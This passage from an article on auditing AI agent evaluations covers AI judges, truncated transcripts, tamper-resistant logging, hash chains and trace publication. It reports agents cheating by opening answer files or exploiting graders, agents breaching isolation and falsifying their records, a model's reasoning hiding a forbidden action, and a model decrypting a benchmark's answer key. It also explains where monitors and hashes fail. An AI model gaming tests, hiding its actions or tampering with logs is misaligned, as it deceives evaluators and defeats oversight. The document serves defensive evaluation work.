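Adding a second model helps only to a limited extent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found fewer of the leaked answers than GPT-5.4 (42%), but 62% of its flags were right. At least one of the two models flagged 75% of the leaks, with about the same share of false alarms as GPT-5.4 alone. Two models can also make the same mistake. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), two AI judges agreed on 93.6% of runs. On 23 mostly difficult cases where they agreed and a person had given a clear label, their answer matched the person's only 18 times.

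The human labels aren't a perfect standard either. Mohl and colleagues let their graders see the AI reviewers' output in the final test, which may have influenced them. They also acknowledge that people probably missed some flaws in long transcripts. In the Scale AI study of newer models by Luo and colleagues, two of the researchers each labelled the same 39 runs and agreed on whether the pass was legitimate in 34. When they added a third category for passes that were unearned but not clearly cheating, they agreed on 31. Luo and colleagues report that their AI judge matched all 31, but these were the cases clear enough for two people to agree on.

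The results also depend on the kind of work. On short programming problems with clear rules, *EvilGenie* (2025) found that GPT-5 raised one false alarm and had no known misses. The paper warns that cheating is probably much harder to detect in large code projects.

### What a reviewer cannot see

A reviewer can also miss something if it sees only part of the record. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), the AI judge received only the first 600 characters of each tool result. If a transcript was longer than 12,000 characters, the software also cut out the middle. A judge with those limits could easily miss an agent opening an answer file halfway through a run.

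Saved traces may also lack the model's reasoning, because many models reason before they act and their providers may not release that text. When the UK institute used a model to scan its hacking transcripts, the scan covered only the agents' visible comments, and one agent left more than three quarters of those blank. Access to the reasoning helps, particularly in judging whether an agent broke a rule knowingly, but in the institute's later tests, described earlier, one model's reasoning often gave no sign of the forbidden action.

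Some evidence never appears in a transcript. *GroundEval* (2026), which checks agents' tool use, misses any document a developer puts in the prompt, because the agent doesn't call a tool to get it. Transcripts also don't normally show which files the grader received or where the final score came from. *BenchShield* records this information from the software that runs the evaluation. It correctly identified whether agents had used an available exploit 96% of the time, compared with 36% for a detector that read only transcripts. This comparison was not independent, and the detectors may have differed in more than the evidence they received.

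### Keeping the record out of the agent's reach

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI evaluation breached their isolation and falsified parts of some of their records, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Evaluators therefore have to consider that agents, as well as people, might tamper with a log.

If the logging program runs inside the agent's container with the agent's permissions, the agent can change or delete the log. It could even delete the log by accident while clearing disk space. *BenchShield* therefore treats the agent, its workspace and any code it runs as untrusted, and keeps the logging program on the host machine, outside the container.

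The harness is well placed to record the trace because everything the model sends or receives passes through it. It can save each message before passing it on, using storage that the agent has no permission to open.

An outside recorder can still save false information. If an agent has modified a program in its container, the recorder will copy whatever that program prints. Comparing several independent records helps catch this. For example, the host's network log may show a download that doesn't appear in the command output.

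### What a hash can prove

A hash, a short string computed from a file's contents, can reveal changes made after the run. A harness can also link the entries in a trace by computing each entry's hash from its contents and the previous entry's hash. If someone edits step 5 of a 100-step run, the hashes from step 5 onwards no longer match.

This only works if the original hash is stored where someone editing the trace can't change it. Anyone who can replace both the trace and its hash can make them match again. The evaluator should therefore publish the final hash, or give it to an outside organisation, as soon as the run ends.

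*Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested what such seals can detect. Its system gives each claim in an agent's answer a "receipt", which uses hashes to tie the claim to a source passage and to the agent's steps. The researchers altered valid receipts in nine ways, such as changing a quotation or the order of events, and the system rejected all 144 altered versions.

In another test, the system accepted all 16 receipts that were intact but whose claims were misleading. This was expected, because the basic check only tests whether at least half the words in a claim appear in the source. For example, if a source says "the fund did not beat the index", the claim "the fund did beat the index" would pass. A stricter checker did better on a separate set of 384 cases, but still accepted 7.3% of the unsupported claims.

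Their system also relies on an honest recorder and computes the seal only after the agent has answered. If someone falsifies an entry before then, or records it wrongly by mistake, the seal protects the wrong version. If HAL had sealed its airline records, every hash would have matched even though 68% of the records contained the grader's actions.

A hash also can't show that the evaluator has released every run. The evaluator could run an agent ten times, hash all ten traces and publish only the best one. To guard against this, the evaluator can announce the number of runs in advance and then account for each one.

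### Publishing traces without giving away the test

The best way to find errors in a trace is to let other people examine it. Liu's audit was possible only because HAL and τ²-bench had published their files. But if the test is secret, publishing the traces also reveals the tasks.

The UK institute published the results of its transcript review but kept its hacking tasks secret, showing invented sample tasks instead. It also withheld the exact instructions it gives agents, in case releasing them affected future tests. As a result, outsiders can't check the findings, though they can still learn from the method.

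HAL encrypts its published traces and provides a script that decrypts them with a fixed passphrase. This keeps the readable text out of search results and makes it less likely to end up in training data. Anyone who wants to read the traces still can, and a capable agent might decrypt them too, as Claude Opus 4.6 did with BrowseComp's answer key. This kind of encryption suits a benchmark whose tasks are already public.

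**Delayed release.** An evaluator can publish the traces once the tasks are no longer in use. This works well for benchmarks that replace their problems regularly, like Trashchenkov's. But people rely on the scores in the meantime. If HAL had waited a year, nobody outside it could have found the missing grades until then. Publishing the hashes with the results would at least let readers confirm later that nobody had changed the traces.

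**Trusted outside access.** Kirgis and colleagues recommend removing sensitive details and letting independent evaluators see traces that can't be public. METR had such access during its investigation at OpenAI, where three researchers worked at the company's offices for a total of six days and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. METR took no payment for the work but accepted free use of OpenAI's models.

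OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report, and it allowed no more than thirty direct quotations from the models' raw reasoning. METR stated at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. The reviewers had far more material than they could read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They also acknowledge that they made some decisions about the report partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in. Readers can't examine the transcripts themselves, so they have to trust the reviewers' judgement.

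If a benchmark's tasks and solutions are already public, keeping the traces secret protects very little, so the evaluator should normally release them. For a secret test, the evaluator can immediately publish hashes and the share of runs graded, let outside reviewers read the full traces, and release the traces to the public once it retires the tasks.
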